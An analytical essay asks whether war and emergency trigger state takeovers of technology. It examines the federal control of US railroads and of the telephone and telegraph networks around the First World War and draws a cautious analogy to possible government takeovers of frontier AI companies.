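# War and national emergency as the trigger for state takeovers of technology

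## The claim and what counts as a state takeover

A state takeover happens when a state gains the power to make the main decisions about a technology or firm that private actors controlled, whether or not it also becomes the owner. For example, the United States government ran the country's railroads, telephones and radio stations during the First World War, and Britain bought out its coal mines and railways after the Second World War. Nationalization, a narrower term, means that ownership of a firm or industry passes to the state, usually for compensation. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably.

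Many of the best-known takeovers happened in wartime, and many of those ended not long after the war did. From this pattern comes a claim in three parts:

1. Takeovers cluster in war and emergency. In calm years states mostly leave working technologies with their private owners.
2. States later release much of what they take. Release means that property, or the power to decide, goes back into private hands.
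3. The same would hold for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. Governments would take over after a crisis rather than before one, and would later hand part of it back.

Someone could accept the clustering and doubt the release, so each needs its own evidence. For clustering in the United States, a good starting point is Hanna's *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009*, which traces a long American tradition of takeovers, especially in times of crisis. His table for the Second World War has more than sixty entries, one of which covers 3,300 coal mines. But Hanna calls his list illustrative, says he sympathizes with public ownership, and wrote the survey to argue that a takeover of the fossil fuel industry is a realistic answer to climate change. He also leaves out state and local governments,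 which take private land every day for things like road improvements. An emergency alone is evidently not enough to cause many takeovers, since his own history shows that Washington responded to the Great Depression, the worst economic emergency of the century, mostly by founding new public enterprises and took over few existing companies.

The word "emergency" can also stretch to cover anything. A shorter list by Hanna, which the history site Bunk republished, includes passenger and freight railroads in the 1970s and the savings and loan industry in the 1980s. The failing companies saw their situations as emergencies, but that doesn't establish that they were national ones. Official declarations don't settle the matter either, because the United States has dozens of declared national emergencies in force at any moment, the oldest of them over Iran since 1979. The claim is meaningful only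 if people could have identified the emergency before the takeover, such as a war or a run on the banks.

The claim about release should account for how long the government held the property. In December 1943 President Roosevelt took over the railroads to prevent a strike, and he returned them after 19 days. During the same war the government took over General Aniline & Film, a German-owned chemical company, and sold it only in March 1965. A simple count of releases would treat these two cases the same. By Hanna's count, the government took effective control of 17 such subsidiaries of German and Japanese companies and held them for a median of seven years. Some effects of a takeover may also remain after the government returns the property. The economic historian Robert Higgs described a ratchet effect, in which government grows in a crisis and afterwards shrinks only part of the way back.

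Whether states take over technologies only in emergencies matters to people who expect governments to steer advanced AI, because many of their plans depend on officials acting before a disaster, for instance by taking custody of a dangerous model or stopping its release. If states wait for an emergency, they will act after the damage, with powers that nobody has thought through. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in The Cairo Review, describes this danger in the United States, where private labs could keep too much autonomy until a crisis forces a rushed and legally improvised intervention. The question matters equally to people who fear an overmighty state, since they would need to watch for takeovers during emergencies and insist that the state give up control afterward. No government has yet taken over a frontier AI company, though, so the argument is by analogy and depends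 on how closely AI resembles the older technologies.

### From a priority order to a legal monopoly

States have several ways of taking control. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they are:

1. A priority order, a legal command that a firm fill a government order before its other orders. During the Covid-19 pandemic American officials used such orders to put vaccine contracts at the front of the queue.
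2. An equity stake, which makes the state a shareholder. In August 2025 the US government took 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel, a marked shift, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, from decades of grants and tax incentives.
3. A conservatorship, in which a public official or agency runs a troubled firm while its shareholders keep their shares. A federal regulator took charge of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in this way in September 2008.
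4. Temporary operation, in which the government runs private property for a limited time and pays the owners. The federal control of American railroads that began in December 1917 is the standard example.
5. Seizure, in which officials take possession of a plant or firm by executive order and ownership stays with its holders. In 1942 Roosevelt seized the S.A. Woods Machine Company, a Massachusetts arms maker that had defied the wartime labor board.
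6. Ownership, by purchase or by expropriation. In 1939 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power corporation, bought most of the generating plants of the Tennessee Electric Power Company for about $78 million.
7. A legal monopoly, in which nobody but the state may own or practice the technology. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 only the US government could own plutonium and enriched uranium.

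The order ranks formal powers, and a state may use a strong power lightly. When Roosevelt seized the railroads in 1943, the government made the railroad presidents colonels and put them in charge of the lines, so little changed apart from a wage increase.

Priority orders and equity stakes often fall short of a takeover. A firm that serves the government first still decides nearly everything else for itself, and a minority shareholder can lose every vote. They belong on the list because a state that combines several of them may end up making the main decisions. The federal government has acquired stakes in 41 companies during President Trump's second term, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, whereas earlier administrations typically bought in during war or crisis and with the approval of Congress. In the financial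 crisis of 2008, for instance, the government took temporary stakes in General Motors, Chrysler and the insurer AIG. According to Built In's *Trump Is Using Your Taxes to Boost Chipmaking and Rare Earths*, equity demands have since become a routine condition of federal support. Counting every stake as a takeover produces a large cluster outside any obvious emergency, but most of it disappears if we count only cases where the state gained control of the main decisions.

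Congress passed the Defense Production Act, the law behind priority orders, in September 1950, about three months into the Korean War. Today, however, the priority power is not an emergency power in the strict sense, meaning one that a statute grants only in war or after an official declaration. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president may use it when he thinks it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", provided he finds that the material is scarce and critical and that defense needs would otherwise seriously disrupt the civilian market. Officials have interpreted national defense broadly, and the uses listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* range from missile production to deliveries of baby formula. According to *Defense Production Act*, a report by GAO,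 Congress's auditor, the same part of the Act also covers allocation, a much broader power that lets agencies decide who gets materials, services and facilities.

A pending bill, which the House Committee on Financial Services approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, would change this by limiting priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Legal conditions like these suggest an important explanation for some of the clustering. Where legislators allow takeovers only in an emergency, takeovers will happen in emergencies, even if officials wanted to act earlier.

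### Who owns and who decides

Ownership is a claim on a firm's property and profits, while control is the power to make its decisions. In private business the same people usually hold both, but in state takeovers ownership and control are often separate.

The government owns shares in Intel but has little control over the company and no seat on its board. Intel had earlier received a $2.2 billion grant under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, with terms for clawing money back and sharing profits. According to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026), the share deal eliminated those terms. On paper, at least, the government had more control over Intel as a grant provider than it has as a shareholder. In U.S. Steel, by contrast, it has almost no ownership but holds a "golden share" that lets it veto decisions such as moving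 the headquarters. Cato's tally of 41 stakes includes both companies, but inclusion is little indication of how much control the government has over either.

In the older American cases, the government mostly took control without ownership. In September 1918 the War Department seized the arms maker Smith & Wesson during a dispute over workers the company had fired for breaking contracts that barred them from joining a union. A federally owned corporation ran the factory until early 1919. Hanna writes that Smith & Wesson technically remained a private company but signed over title to its property, could make a profit of only one dollar, and gave up practically every operating decision.

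The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, which courts usually measure by what a willing buyer would have paid at the time. The rule covers both temporary and permanent takings, so the government must still pay for a lawful takeover. After Smith & Wesson got its factory back, it received 30 percent of what it had claimed.

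A state can control a company's decisions without owning its shares, so ownership mostly adds the profits and a longer period of control. A seizure order lapses when the war ends or the statute behind it expires, while an owner can keep the company until it chooses to sell. This is probably part of why the U.S. government still held General Aniline & Film twenty years after World War II, though a long lawsuit by a Swiss company that claimed the shares also delayed the sale.

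Arguments about nationalization go wrong when people leave this distinction out. During the banking crisis, Elliott's *Bank Nationalization* (2009) complained that people were talking past each other because they meant different things by the word. At the time, Citigroup had in effect proposed to give the government 30 to 40 percent of its shares, while officials were trying to calm markets by stressing that they wanted to avoid nationalization. The AI debate has the same problem. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* rejects both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright government ownership, and "soft" nationalization, meaning equity stakes or wealth-sharing partnerships. Others use soft nationalization more broadly, for growing state control over AI companies through contracts, orders, stakes and rules, without full ownership.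 The broader use seems better. If the worry is who decides, sorting by ownership alone gets things backwards, because it puts a passive shareholding closer to nationalization than the wartime seizure of a factory. For AI, The Cairo Review looks instead at who has custody of a model, who may release it, who gets access, and who has the final word.

### Building, triggers and motives

A state can also build a technology itself or pay contractors to build it to order. This is not a takeover, however much the state spends, because nobody in the private sector loses control of anything. The Tennessee Valley Authority built its own dams and power plants, but it also carried out a takeover when it bought out a private company that had sued to stop it and lost. Counting state-built technologies as takeovers would make takeovers seem more clustered around wars than they are, since states build many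 technologies from scratch in wartime, including the atomic bomb. The Tennessee buyout does suggest that building can lead to a takeover, because a private firm competing with the state may decide to sell.

A trigger is the event that led a state to act when it did, whereas a motive is a reason it already had. The American takeover of telephones and telegraphs shows the difference. President Grant had supported nationalizing the telegraph in the nineteenth century, and before the war Congress had debated at length whether to put both networks under the Post Office, with the telephone company AT&T lobbying against it. Nothing came of these proposals. Then in July 1918 Congress authorized a wartime takeover, and President Wilson carried it out six days after signing the resolution. The decades-old motive had not been enough to bring about a takeover in peacetime, and the war alone doesn't explain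 it either, because Wilson left many other industries in private hands.

It is harder to say how much the war mattered. It may have created a problem that private owners could not solve, in which case we would expect officials to willingly give the technology back once the problem goes away. Or it may mainly have given officials the votes and legal powers to do something they already wanted, in which case we would expect them to try to keep the technology. Both explanations predict the takeover but they predict different behavior afterwards, so the months after a war or crisis ends are often more informative than the takeover itself.

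### Five questions for every case

Cases as different as a telephone network and a uranium plant are hard to compare without fixed questions. Five cover most of what matters:

1. Who held the technology before the state stepped in?
2. What set off the takeover?
3. What legal power did the state use?
4. How long did the takeover last?
5. What did the state keep afterwards?

One example, described by Hanna, is the drug company Merck & Co., which was the American subsidiary of a German firm, E. Merck, before the First World War. The war with Germany led the government to seize the company under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which the government used to take property from German-affiliated owners and sell it to help pay for the war. The takeover ended in 1919, when a group led by the company's former owners bought it at auction.

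The last question is the one most likely to be answered carelessly. The government kept no part of Merck, so a simple tally would show that it released the whole company to much the same people. But that would leave out that the buyers had to agree to separate completely from the German parent, and that two companies still operate under the Merck name.

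## American railroads under federal control, 1917 to 1920

In August 1916, before the United States entered the First World War, Congress passed an Army spending act that gave the president a new power to take possession of any transportation system in time of war. He could use it to move troops and war material, shutting out other traffic if necessary. Congress declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917, but President Wilson waited until December 26 to take over the railroads, while they tried and failed to coordinate their operations.

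Most of the country's freight moved by rail, and nobody could direct all of it. About 2,900 companies owned the lines, but only 185 ran major systems. Many of the big companies competed for traffic between the same cities.

### Eight months of voluntary coordination

Soon after the declaration of war, the railroad companies set up a committee of five executives, the Railroads' War Board, to run the lines as much like one system as possible. It could ask companies to cooperate but couldn't compel them. According to Financial History (2024), the magazine of the Museum of American Finance, the board did fairly well at first. It sent empty cars where shippers most needed them, held back freight bound for crowded places and insisted on full loads. By July only 60,000 cars sat at the East Coast ports, and the shortage of empty cars had shrunk to 33,000. But by early November the ports had more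 than 180,000 loaded cars again, and the shortage was over 148,000.

The railroad companies had little to spare at the start. Financial History reports a shortage of more than 114,000 cars at the end of 1916, after a year in which freight traffic rose 32 percent and revenue only 17 percent. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal agency that regulated railroad rates, had rejected some rate increases and ordered some rate cuts.

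The war then sent most of the new freight in one direction, toward the Atlantic ports. Cars went east full and didn't come back quickly enough. Some coal companies had to cut production by as much as 40 percent for lack of cars (Johnson, *The Wilsonians As War Managers*, 1977). Without coal, ships couldn't leave port, and while they sat there, the railroads had nowhere to unload the next trains.

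Government buying made the congestion worse. According to Roads to the Great War (2024), a history blog, military contracts paid manufacturers once their goods were on a train, so factories shipped as soon as they finished, whether or not anyone at the other end could unload. Each Army supply bureau pushed its own shipments. Officials could also issue priority tags for urgent freight without limit. *The Great Railroad War*, a Railway Age review of a book by Rudolph Daniels, reports that as much as 85 percent of freight in some regions ended up with priority. With most trains marked urgent, railroad yards could not tell which to move first.

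Antitrust law was another obstacle, because it prohibited the obvious remedy, which was for competing companies to pool their cars and share the traffic. The War Board asked the attorney general to promise not to prosecute, and he refused. In late November the board ordered pooling anyway for everything east of Chicago. A week later the ICC told Congress that voluntary action would never be enough. It recommended that the government either suspend most of the antitrust laws so that the companies could operate as one, or take over the railroads.

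Wilson chose the takeover and gave a financial reason for it. Wilson (1917) wrote in *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems* that the executives had done all they could, but running the lines as a unit meant taking traffic from some companies and giving it to others. If the quickest route for a trainload of shells ran over a competitor's track, the competitor got the revenue. The committee had no power to compensate the company that lost the traffic, and some companies had already lost money by obeying its orders. Wilson also pointed out that every other great power in the war had already taken control of its railroads.

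This account is fair but leaves out the government's part in the crisis. Johnson blames the administration for much of it. In the summer of 1917 the coal operators had agreed with the interior secretary on a maximum price of about $3 a ton. The administration repudiated the deal, and in August Wilson fixed the price at about $2. Output fell just when the country needed to stock up for winter. If officials had bought supplies more sensibly, limited the priority tags and allowed pooling, the railroads might have coped in private hands. The war certainly triggered the takeover, but it is much less certain that it had to. The owners don't seem to have resisted. In Daniels's account, as Railway Age reports it, the War Board and the railroad managers appealed to the government to run the lines as one large system.

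The takeover did not quickly relieve the congestion. In January 1918 two blizzards hit the Midwest, harbors froze, and Harry Garfield, the official in charge of fuel, ordered nearly all factories east of the Mississippi to close for five days. Johnson thinks the order was needlessly radical and that an embargo on freight other than coal would have worked better. The congestion began to ease in February, with milder weather and embargoes of this kind.

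### What the government owed the owners

Wilson's (1917) proclamation covered the railroads and their associated shipping lines, terminals, warehouses and sleeping cars, and it appointed Treasury Secretary William G. McAdoo as Director General of Railroads. Apart from lines the railroads used themselves, the telephone and telegraph networks came under federal control separately, seven months later. McAdoo's new agency, the United States Railroad Administration, began work before Congress had decided how much to pay the railroads.

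U.S. Congress (1918) settled that in the Federal Control Act of March 21. Each company would receive an annual rent of up to its average railway operating income over the three years ending June 30, 1917. Operating income is what remains of revenue after running costs and most taxes, and before interest and dividends. If a railroad's income in the three years was I₁, I₂ and I₃, then:

annual rent = (I₁ + I₂ + I₃) / 3

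The ICC calculated the average for each company. For the Western Pacific, which ran between Salt Lake City and the San Francisco Bay, it came to $1.9 million a year, according to *USRA and Utah Railroads*, a railroad history. That makes about $4.1 million over the 26 months of federal control. If the line had earned $3 million in 1918, the government would have paid the owners $1.9 million and kept the other $1.1 million. If it had earned only $1 million, the Treasury would have made up the missing $900,000.

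Because a company's income no longer depended on its traffic, McAdoo could send freight by any route without ruining anyone, which removed the difficulty that had defeated the War Board. The arrangement also moved all the financial risk to the government, and the rent was generous because two of the three base years were boom years. The rent for the whole system was roughly $900 million a year, so the total of just over $1 billion in Financial History is closer to one year's rent than to the full amount.

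Congress added several protections for both sides:

- The government had to return each railroad in substantially as good repair as it had found it.
- The president could order a company to build track or buy equipment and charge it for the cost.
- Companies couldn't raise their dividends above the usual rate without the president's approval.
- A company that disliked its rent could go to a board of three referees and then to the Court of Claims, and could draw up to 90 percent of the estimated amount in the meantime.
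- Where receivership or other exceptional conditions had distorted the base years, the president could agree to a different figure.

Disputes were still likely. In April 1920 the Western Pacific claimed more than $14.3 million from the Railroad Administration for lost income and damage to its track and equipment, and it also wanted property returned.

Federal control could last for the war and a reasonable time afterwards, but no more than 21 months from the president's proclamation that ratifications of a peace treaty had been exchanged. Congress also declared that the Act was emergency legislation and had no bearing on future policy about railroad ownership. The 21 months never began because the Senate refused to ratify the Treaty of Versailles, so this limit did not force Wilson and Congress to return the railroads when they decided to do so.

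At first the companies' officers went on running the trains under the companies' names. McAdoo later divided the country into seven regions and put an experienced railroad executive in charge of each. These executives and the managers under them had to give up their positions with the companies. The company presidents who stayed behind looked after the shareholders and had no say in operations. The government had taken the main decisions away from the owners, but it had little choice but to leave them to railroad men, since no federal department knew how to run a railroad.

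### Rates, wages and the loss

Most of the figures for the first seven months come from McAdoo (1918), in *Report to the President*, and he was reporting on his own work. He said that the eastern lines had 180,000 loaded cars above the normal number when he took over and none by September. Part of the credit belongs to the spring. The changes he lists are plausible improvements all the same, and competing companies would have struggled to make most of them:

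- He cut passenger trains that duplicated each other, 21 million train-miles a year of them in the West alone.
- He sent freight by shorter routes, such as one from Los Angeles to Dallas and Fort Worth that saved more than 500 miles.
- He combined ticket offices and stopped the railroads from advertising against each other, for an estimated saving of $23.6 million.
- He replaced a reported 2,023 styles of freight car with 12 standard types for new orders.

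Total freight traffic in 1918 was only two or three percent higher than in 1917. The improvement was mostly in getting the right freight to the ports.

Costs rose far more than traffic. McAdoo raised pay on a sliding scale, from 43 percent above the 1915 level for the lowest-paid workers to no increase for those who earned $250 a month. He recognized a basic eight-hour day and ordered that women and Black workers receive the same pay as white men for similar work. To cover the higher wages and the higher price of coal and supplies, he raised freight rates by an average of 25 percent and set a minimum passenger fare of three cents a mile.

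After paying the railroad companies their rent, the Railroad Administration lost about $226 million in 1918. The usual estimate of the net cost to the Treasury for all 26 months, including settlements with the companies, is around $1.1 billion.

Opponents of public ownership took federal control as proof that the government couldn't run a business, and they had some evidence. The railroads employed more people in 1919 than in 1918, although freight traffic fell by about a tenth. Late in 1919 the government also signed national agreements with the shop workers' unions that set detailed rules about who could do which job. But the eight-hour day required more workers to run the same trains, so the larger workforce wasn't all waste.

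The timing of the rate increase explains more of the loss. McAdoo backdated the wage increase to January 1918, but the higher rates only took effect in June, so revenue from the old rates had to cover about five months of higher wages. His successor, Walker Hines, held rates steady through 1919 while prices kept rising. A private company in that position would have cut its dividend, but the government owed the owners a fixed rent based on two very profitable years.

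The railroads' finances after they returned to private management also count against the charge of bad federal management. Congress guaranteed the companies' income for another six months, which cost the Treasury roughly half a billion dollars, or over $80 million a month, compared with about $43 million a month under federal control. The comparison is imperfect because a guaranteed company has little reason to economize, and a federal board awarded a large pay rise during those months. Still, in August 1920 the ICC allowed freight rate increases of 25 to 40 percent, depending on the region, so private managers evidently couldn't cover the new costs at the old rates either. Wartime prices and the delay in raising rates probably account for most of the loss under federal control, and generous labor terms for a smaller part.

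### The Plumb Plan and the return to the owners

When the fighting stopped in November 1918, nobody had a firm plan for the railroads. In December, McAdoo, who had already announced that he was leaving, asked Congress to extend federal control for five years, which he thought would give a unified system a fair test in peacetime. Hines replaced him in January 1919, and Congress never granted the extension.

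The railroad unions wanted public ownership. Glenn Plumb, one of their lawyers, proposed in 1919 that the government buy the railroads with public bonds and lease them to a new corporation, with 15 directors drawn equally from the public, the managers and the workers. The government and the employees would split any surplus equally, and if the government's half grew large enough, the Interstate Commerce Commission would have to lower rates. The Plumb Plan would have made permanent the unions' gains of 1918, including national bargaining with one employer. Plumb also argued that the price should reflect what investors had really put into the railroads, which he thought was much less than the railroads had issued in stocks and bonds.

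The owners wanted their property back, but few wanted to return to the conditions of 1916. They had spent years asking for higher rates and for permission to cooperate. Investors in railroad securities campaigned for a law requiring the ICC to set rates high enough to give the companies a fair return. According to Daniels, everyone involved wanted some degree of government control.

The Plumb Plan never came close to passing. Its supporters argued for public ownership in a year of large strikes and national panic about communism, and shippers and travelers blamed federal control for higher rates and late trains. Wilson announced in December 1919 that he would return the railroads on March 1, 1920, which left Congress just over two months to agree on terms. Congress passed the Transportation Act in late February, by 250 votes to 150 in the House and 47 to 17 in the Senate.

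Congress's *Transportation Act of 1920* returned the railroads to their owners, who ran the trains again but did not regain all the decision-making power they had held before the war.

| Decision | Before the takeover | Under federal control | After March 1920 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the trains | Companies | Railroad Administration | Companies, subject to ICC orders in an emergency |
| Rates | Companies, with ICC power to block increases and set maximums | Director General, with ICC review after complaints | Companies, with ICC power to set maximums and minimums |
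| Wages | Companies and unions, though Congress had set an eight-hour day for train crews in 1916 | Director General | Companies and unions, with a federal Railroad Labor Board to rule on disputes |
| Issuing stocks and bonds | Companies, under some state rules | Companies, with the president's approval | Companies, with ICC approval |
| Building or abandoning lines | Companies, under some state rules | Director General | Companies, with ICC approval |

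Congress also told the ICC to set rates so that the railroads as a group could earn about 5.5 percent on the value of their property, and it let the government take half of any company's earnings above 6 percent. The ICC was to plan the merger of the railroads into a limited number of large systems, whereas before the war federal lawyers had sued to break up railroad combinations.

Federal control of the railroads looks like a good example of the ratchet effect, since the government returned the railroads but kept more power over them than it had in 1916. But some of that growth in power would probably have come without a war. Congress had strengthened the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1906 and again in 1910, and in 1916 it set up a joint committee to review railroad regulation. The owners had lobbied for some of the new powers, especially the power to set minimum rates. Federal control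 seems to have changed the direction of policy, from enforcing competition toward managing the railroads as one system, because two years of unified operation had made that look workable.

Congress later undid some of the new arrangements. It abolished the Labor Board in 1926, after a national strike over wage cuts the board had approved, and in 1933 it repealed the rule that took half of high earnings. The Railroad Administration continued for years after the railroads returned to private control because it still had claims to settle. In *Proclamation, December 14, 1925*, Coolidge (1925) appointed a new Director General and listed the Army act of 1916 among his legal authorities.

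### Why the railroads stayed private in the Second World War

When the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941, President Roosevelt had the same power over the railroads as Wilson, but he left them with their owners. They carried about 80 percent more freight in 1944 than in 1918, and the Railway Age reviewer points out that they did so with fewer cars and locomotives and less congestion. The reviewer thinks the big difference was that the railroads remained in private hands. He spent most of his career in public relations for the railroads' trade association and made this comparison as part of his job.

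The freight figures are sound, but other things had changed besides ownership. In the first war nearly everything went to a few Atlantic ports, whereas in the second the fighting in the Pacific sent a large share of the traffic west, so fewer cars returned empty. By then the Depression had also left the railroads with spare capacity, locomotives were more powerful, and pipelines and trucks carried some of the load.

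The government had also learned from the winter of 1917. Within two weeks of Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt created the Office of Defense Transportation under Joseph Eastman, a veteran ICC commissioner. Eastman set minimum loads for freight cars. Officials issued permits for export freight so that it left the factory only when a port could handle it, a check that the old contracts and priority tags had lacked. In 1942 Congress allowed officials to exempt wartime agreements between companies from the antitrust laws, which was close to the first of the two options the ICC had offered in December 1917.

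The Transportation Act of 1920 gave the ICC standing authority, in an emergency, to redirect freight cars, order companies to share terminals and decide which traffic should go first. In 1917 nobody in Washington had held all of those powers short of a takeover. By 1941 the government could get most of what it had wanted from federal control while the companies kept their property, profits and losses. The powers left over from the first takeover may also have made a second one less necessary, an effect that a count of takeovers alone would miss.

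The national rail network stayed under private control during the Second World War except for 19 days, after Roosevelt seized it in December 1943 to prevent a strike. Trains were moving well at the time, so this seizure belongs with the many wartime seizures that arose from labor disputes. His legal authority came partly from the 1916 act that Wilson had used.

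## American telephones, telegraphs and radio, 1917 to 1920

The federal government took over the country's telephone and telegraph lines at the end of July 1918, seven months after the railroads, although the lines, unlike the railroads, were working. It had already been running radio for more than a year. The takeover covered about 22 million miles of telephone wire and 2.8 million miles of telegraph wire, according to *America* (1918), a report in New Zealand's Hawera & Normanby Star. AT&T's Bell System had a little over half of the telephone market in 1913, and independent companies had the rest. Western Union and the much smaller Postal Telegraph Company carried most of the telegrams.

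### Burleson's campaign and the threatened strike

Albert Burleson became Postmaster General in 1913 and wanted the Post Office to own the telegraph and telephone networks. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) traces his campaign to his first annual report, that December, which called for public ownership of the telegraph and argued that the same logic applied to the telephone. Two months later he sent the Senate a report of nearly 150 pages making the case. By then the United States was the only major country without a publicly owned telephone system.

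AT&T campaigned hard against Burleson, and Wilson, who as a scholar had written that regulation was usually better than public ownership, did not help him. In December 1913 Wilson's administration settled with AT&T. Under the settlement, known as the Kingsbury Commitment, the company agreed to stop buying its direct competitors, sell its stake in Western Union and connect independent companies to its long-distance lines. Burleson kept asking for public ownership in his annual reports. In January 1918 Representative James Aswell introduced a bill for permanent government operation of the telephones, but it died in committee.

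After Western Union refused to accept a union and arbitration by the wartime labor board failed, the telegraph operators' union, which had already postponed one strike, set another for July 8, 1918. In late June Aswell introduced a new resolution, this time for government control only while the war lasted. Burleson told Congress that a strike could paralyze much of the system and that spies might use the lines. The House committee heard only three witnesses, Burleson and the secretaries of war and the navy, all of whom already favored public ownership.

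Wilson endorsed the resolution and promised to use the power only if the telegraph operators went on strike. His support decided the matter. Martin Madden, a Republican who distrusted Burleson, conceded that no member of the House would refuse Wilson a power he said he needed to win the war. The House passed the resolution by 222 votes to 4. The resolution, as quoted in Wilson's *A Proclamation* (1918), let the president take any telegraph, telephone, cable or radio system whenever he thought it "necessary for the national security or defense". His control had to end when he proclaimed the exchange of ratifications of a peace treaty.

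The union called off the strike at the request of the Secretary of Labor about a week before Wilson signed the resolution on July 16. Wilson still ordered the takeover of the lines on July 22, effective at the end of the month.

The threat of a strike had been real, and a long one could have done damage, especially because the railroads relied on the telegraph to run their trains. But the strike threatened telegraph service, not telephone service. According to Purple Motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems* (2010), a blog post by an economist at the federal communications regulator, no specific wartime need, including the railroads', clearly justified taking every telephone system. Western Union's president said he would rather have a government takeover than a union, but he also told senators that he saw no need for a takeover, least of all of telephones.

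The best evidence of what Burleson wanted is a message to Congress that he drafted in Wilson's voice on November 29, 1918, eighteen days after the armistice. The message, *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems* (Burleson 1918), asked Congress to keep the wires and buy them. He valued the Bell System at about $1.2 billion, the other telephone companies at up to $400 million and the telegraph companies at up to $185 million. He thought the government could borrow so much more cheaply than the companies that the savings would pay for everything in about 25 years. He repeated the arguments he had been making for years and didn't mention strikes or spies. Other governments ran their own wires, and hundreds of thousands of Americans had to pay for two telephones because competing networks didn't connect.

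The takeover of the telephones and telegraphs is the clearest American case of a war letting officials carry out an existing plan. The plan was Postmaster General Burleson's, and it is less certain that Wilson shared it. The war made Wilson willing to ask Congress for control of the lines, which he had not been before.

### Federal control on AT&T's terms

Congress said almost nothing about how to run the wires or what to pay for them, as it had for the railroads, so Burleson settled both questions himself. Because the Post Office had nobody who could manage a telephone network, on August 1 he told all the companies' officers and employees to continue their present duties. From January 1919 a board made up entirely of industry executives ran the system.

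Theodore Vail, AT&T's president, had gone to his first meeting with Burleson believing that the government probably meant to keep his company's property. Burleson had expected an autocrat who cared only about dividends. They got on so well that Burleson came to treat Vail as a confidential adviser. Burleson also assured him that he did not plan to operate the telephones permanently, which is hard to reconcile with the message Burleson drafted in November. When they discussed compensation, Vail told Burleson to set the amount himself.

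The contract that Burleson approved in October 1918 was generous to AT&T:

- The government promised to keep the property in its existing state of repair and to pay the taxes and license fees.
- It maintained AT&T's dividend of $8 a share.
- Bell's local companies went on paying AT&T a fee of 4.5 percent.
- The allowance for depreciation, the yearly wear on equipment, was 5.72 percent, which Janson and Yoo consider fairly high.
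- The government covered any injuries or expenses that arose during its control.

As with the railroads, the owners had a safe income and the Treasury took the risk.

Burleson could be much harder on companies that resisted him, such as the owners of the ocean cables. On November 2, 1918, nine days before the armistice, Wilson signed a proclamation taking over the cables, but Burleson did not issue the order assuming control until November 18, a week after the armistice. Critics concluded that he wanted permanent control of the whole communications system. He did have a practical argument, since one cable system had recently broken down and he wanted to be able to send its traffic over the other. But in December he was still citing "the present emergency" as the reason the two main cable companies had to operate as one.

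Clarence Mackay, the president of the Commercial Cable Company, refused to combine his cables with those of his rival Western Union. Burleson put Western Union's president in charge of them. Mackay's company kept resisting, and in March 1919 Burleson stripped its officers, directors and owners of any say in running it.

### Higher rates and the Dakota Central case

Vail had worried that he wouldn't be able to raise money for expansion under federal control. Western Union's president correctly assured him that the government would raise his rates. Four weeks after the takeover, Burleson let telephone companies charge new customers for installation, which AT&T had wanted for years. Customers whose service cost $2 a month or less paid $5 to get connected, and those with the most expensive lines paid $15. Burleson justified the charge as a way to save labor and materials in wartime. After the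 armistice he cut it to $3.50 but made it permanent.

Long-distance rates rose by 20 percent in January 1919, with large discounts at night to spread calls over the day. In March Burleson approved higher local rates as well. The increases came to about $50 million in total, but the system still lost money. The Treasury had to pay a little over $13 million, of which AT&T received $9 million after forgiving another $4 million. Nathan Kingsbury, the AT&T vice president who had negotiated the 1913 settlement, told Congress that the system lost money because expenses had gone up before rates did. AT&T's payroll had grown from $110 million in 1915 to $175 million in 1919. The railroads' losses had partly the same cause but were far larger.

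Before the war, state commissions had set most telephone rates, and they went to court over the increases. Judges in ten states blocked about $16 million of the increases. In South Dakota, the dispute concerned a clause in the 1918 resolution that preserved the states' "lawful police regulations". The police power is a state's general authority to regulate for the public good, and states had long used it to control telephone rates. The South Dakota Supreme Court (1919) thought the case depended entirely on the meaning of this clause and considered arguments about the war power irrelevant. It ruled against the telephone companies.

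The state's other good argument was that Congress had expressly authorized the president to set railroad rates but had put no such provision in the telephone resolution. Federal lawyers replied that people don't ordinarily think of a price list as a police regulation. They also said that an injunction would force the United States to provide service at rates it had abolished and to bear any loss.

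On June 2, 1919, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the state court by eight votes to one in *Dakota Cent. Tel. Co. v. South Dakota*. It held that Congress could take over the telephones under its war power and that the government, having taken the whole business and its revenue, could set local rates too. The justices refused to consider whether conditions in 1918 had justified the takeover or whether officials had acted from proper motives, saying those questions belonged to the executive. The fighting had been over for almost seven months, but the United States was still legally at war. The ruling meant that only Congress could judge whether the emergency had been a pretext.

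### The return of the lines in 1919

By the time Burleson won in court, he had few supporters left. The state commissions had lost their power over rates, and customers who had hoped that public ownership would mean cheaper calls were paying more. Aswell said that if government control meant higher rates, he owed Congress and his constituents an apology for his resolution.

Labor had also turned against Burleson. Telephone operators in New England struck in April 1919, and Burleson insisted that government employees had no right to strike. Telegraph operators walked out in June. Officials had defended the takeover as a way to keep the wires running, but it had not prevented strikes, and it had made the government the employer that workers were striking against. The head of an association of Western Union employees told Congress that, unlike the railroad workers, his members wanted private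 control back.

In May 1919, AT&T and the independent companies asked Congress to return their property. Burleson wanted to keep the wires, but as a fallback he proposed a law that would let telephone and telegraph companies merge with the approval of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Congress voted in June to return the lines, and Wilson signed the law on July 11. Federal control ended at midnight on July 31, though the 1918 resolution had allowed it to continue until the peace treaty.

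The new rates stayed in force for up to four months after the companies returned to private control, which gave them time to apply to state regulators. AT&T also kept the installation charge. Burleson had set uniform long-distance rates across the country, so calls from cities helped pay for calls from the countryside. State commissions later did much the same within their states.

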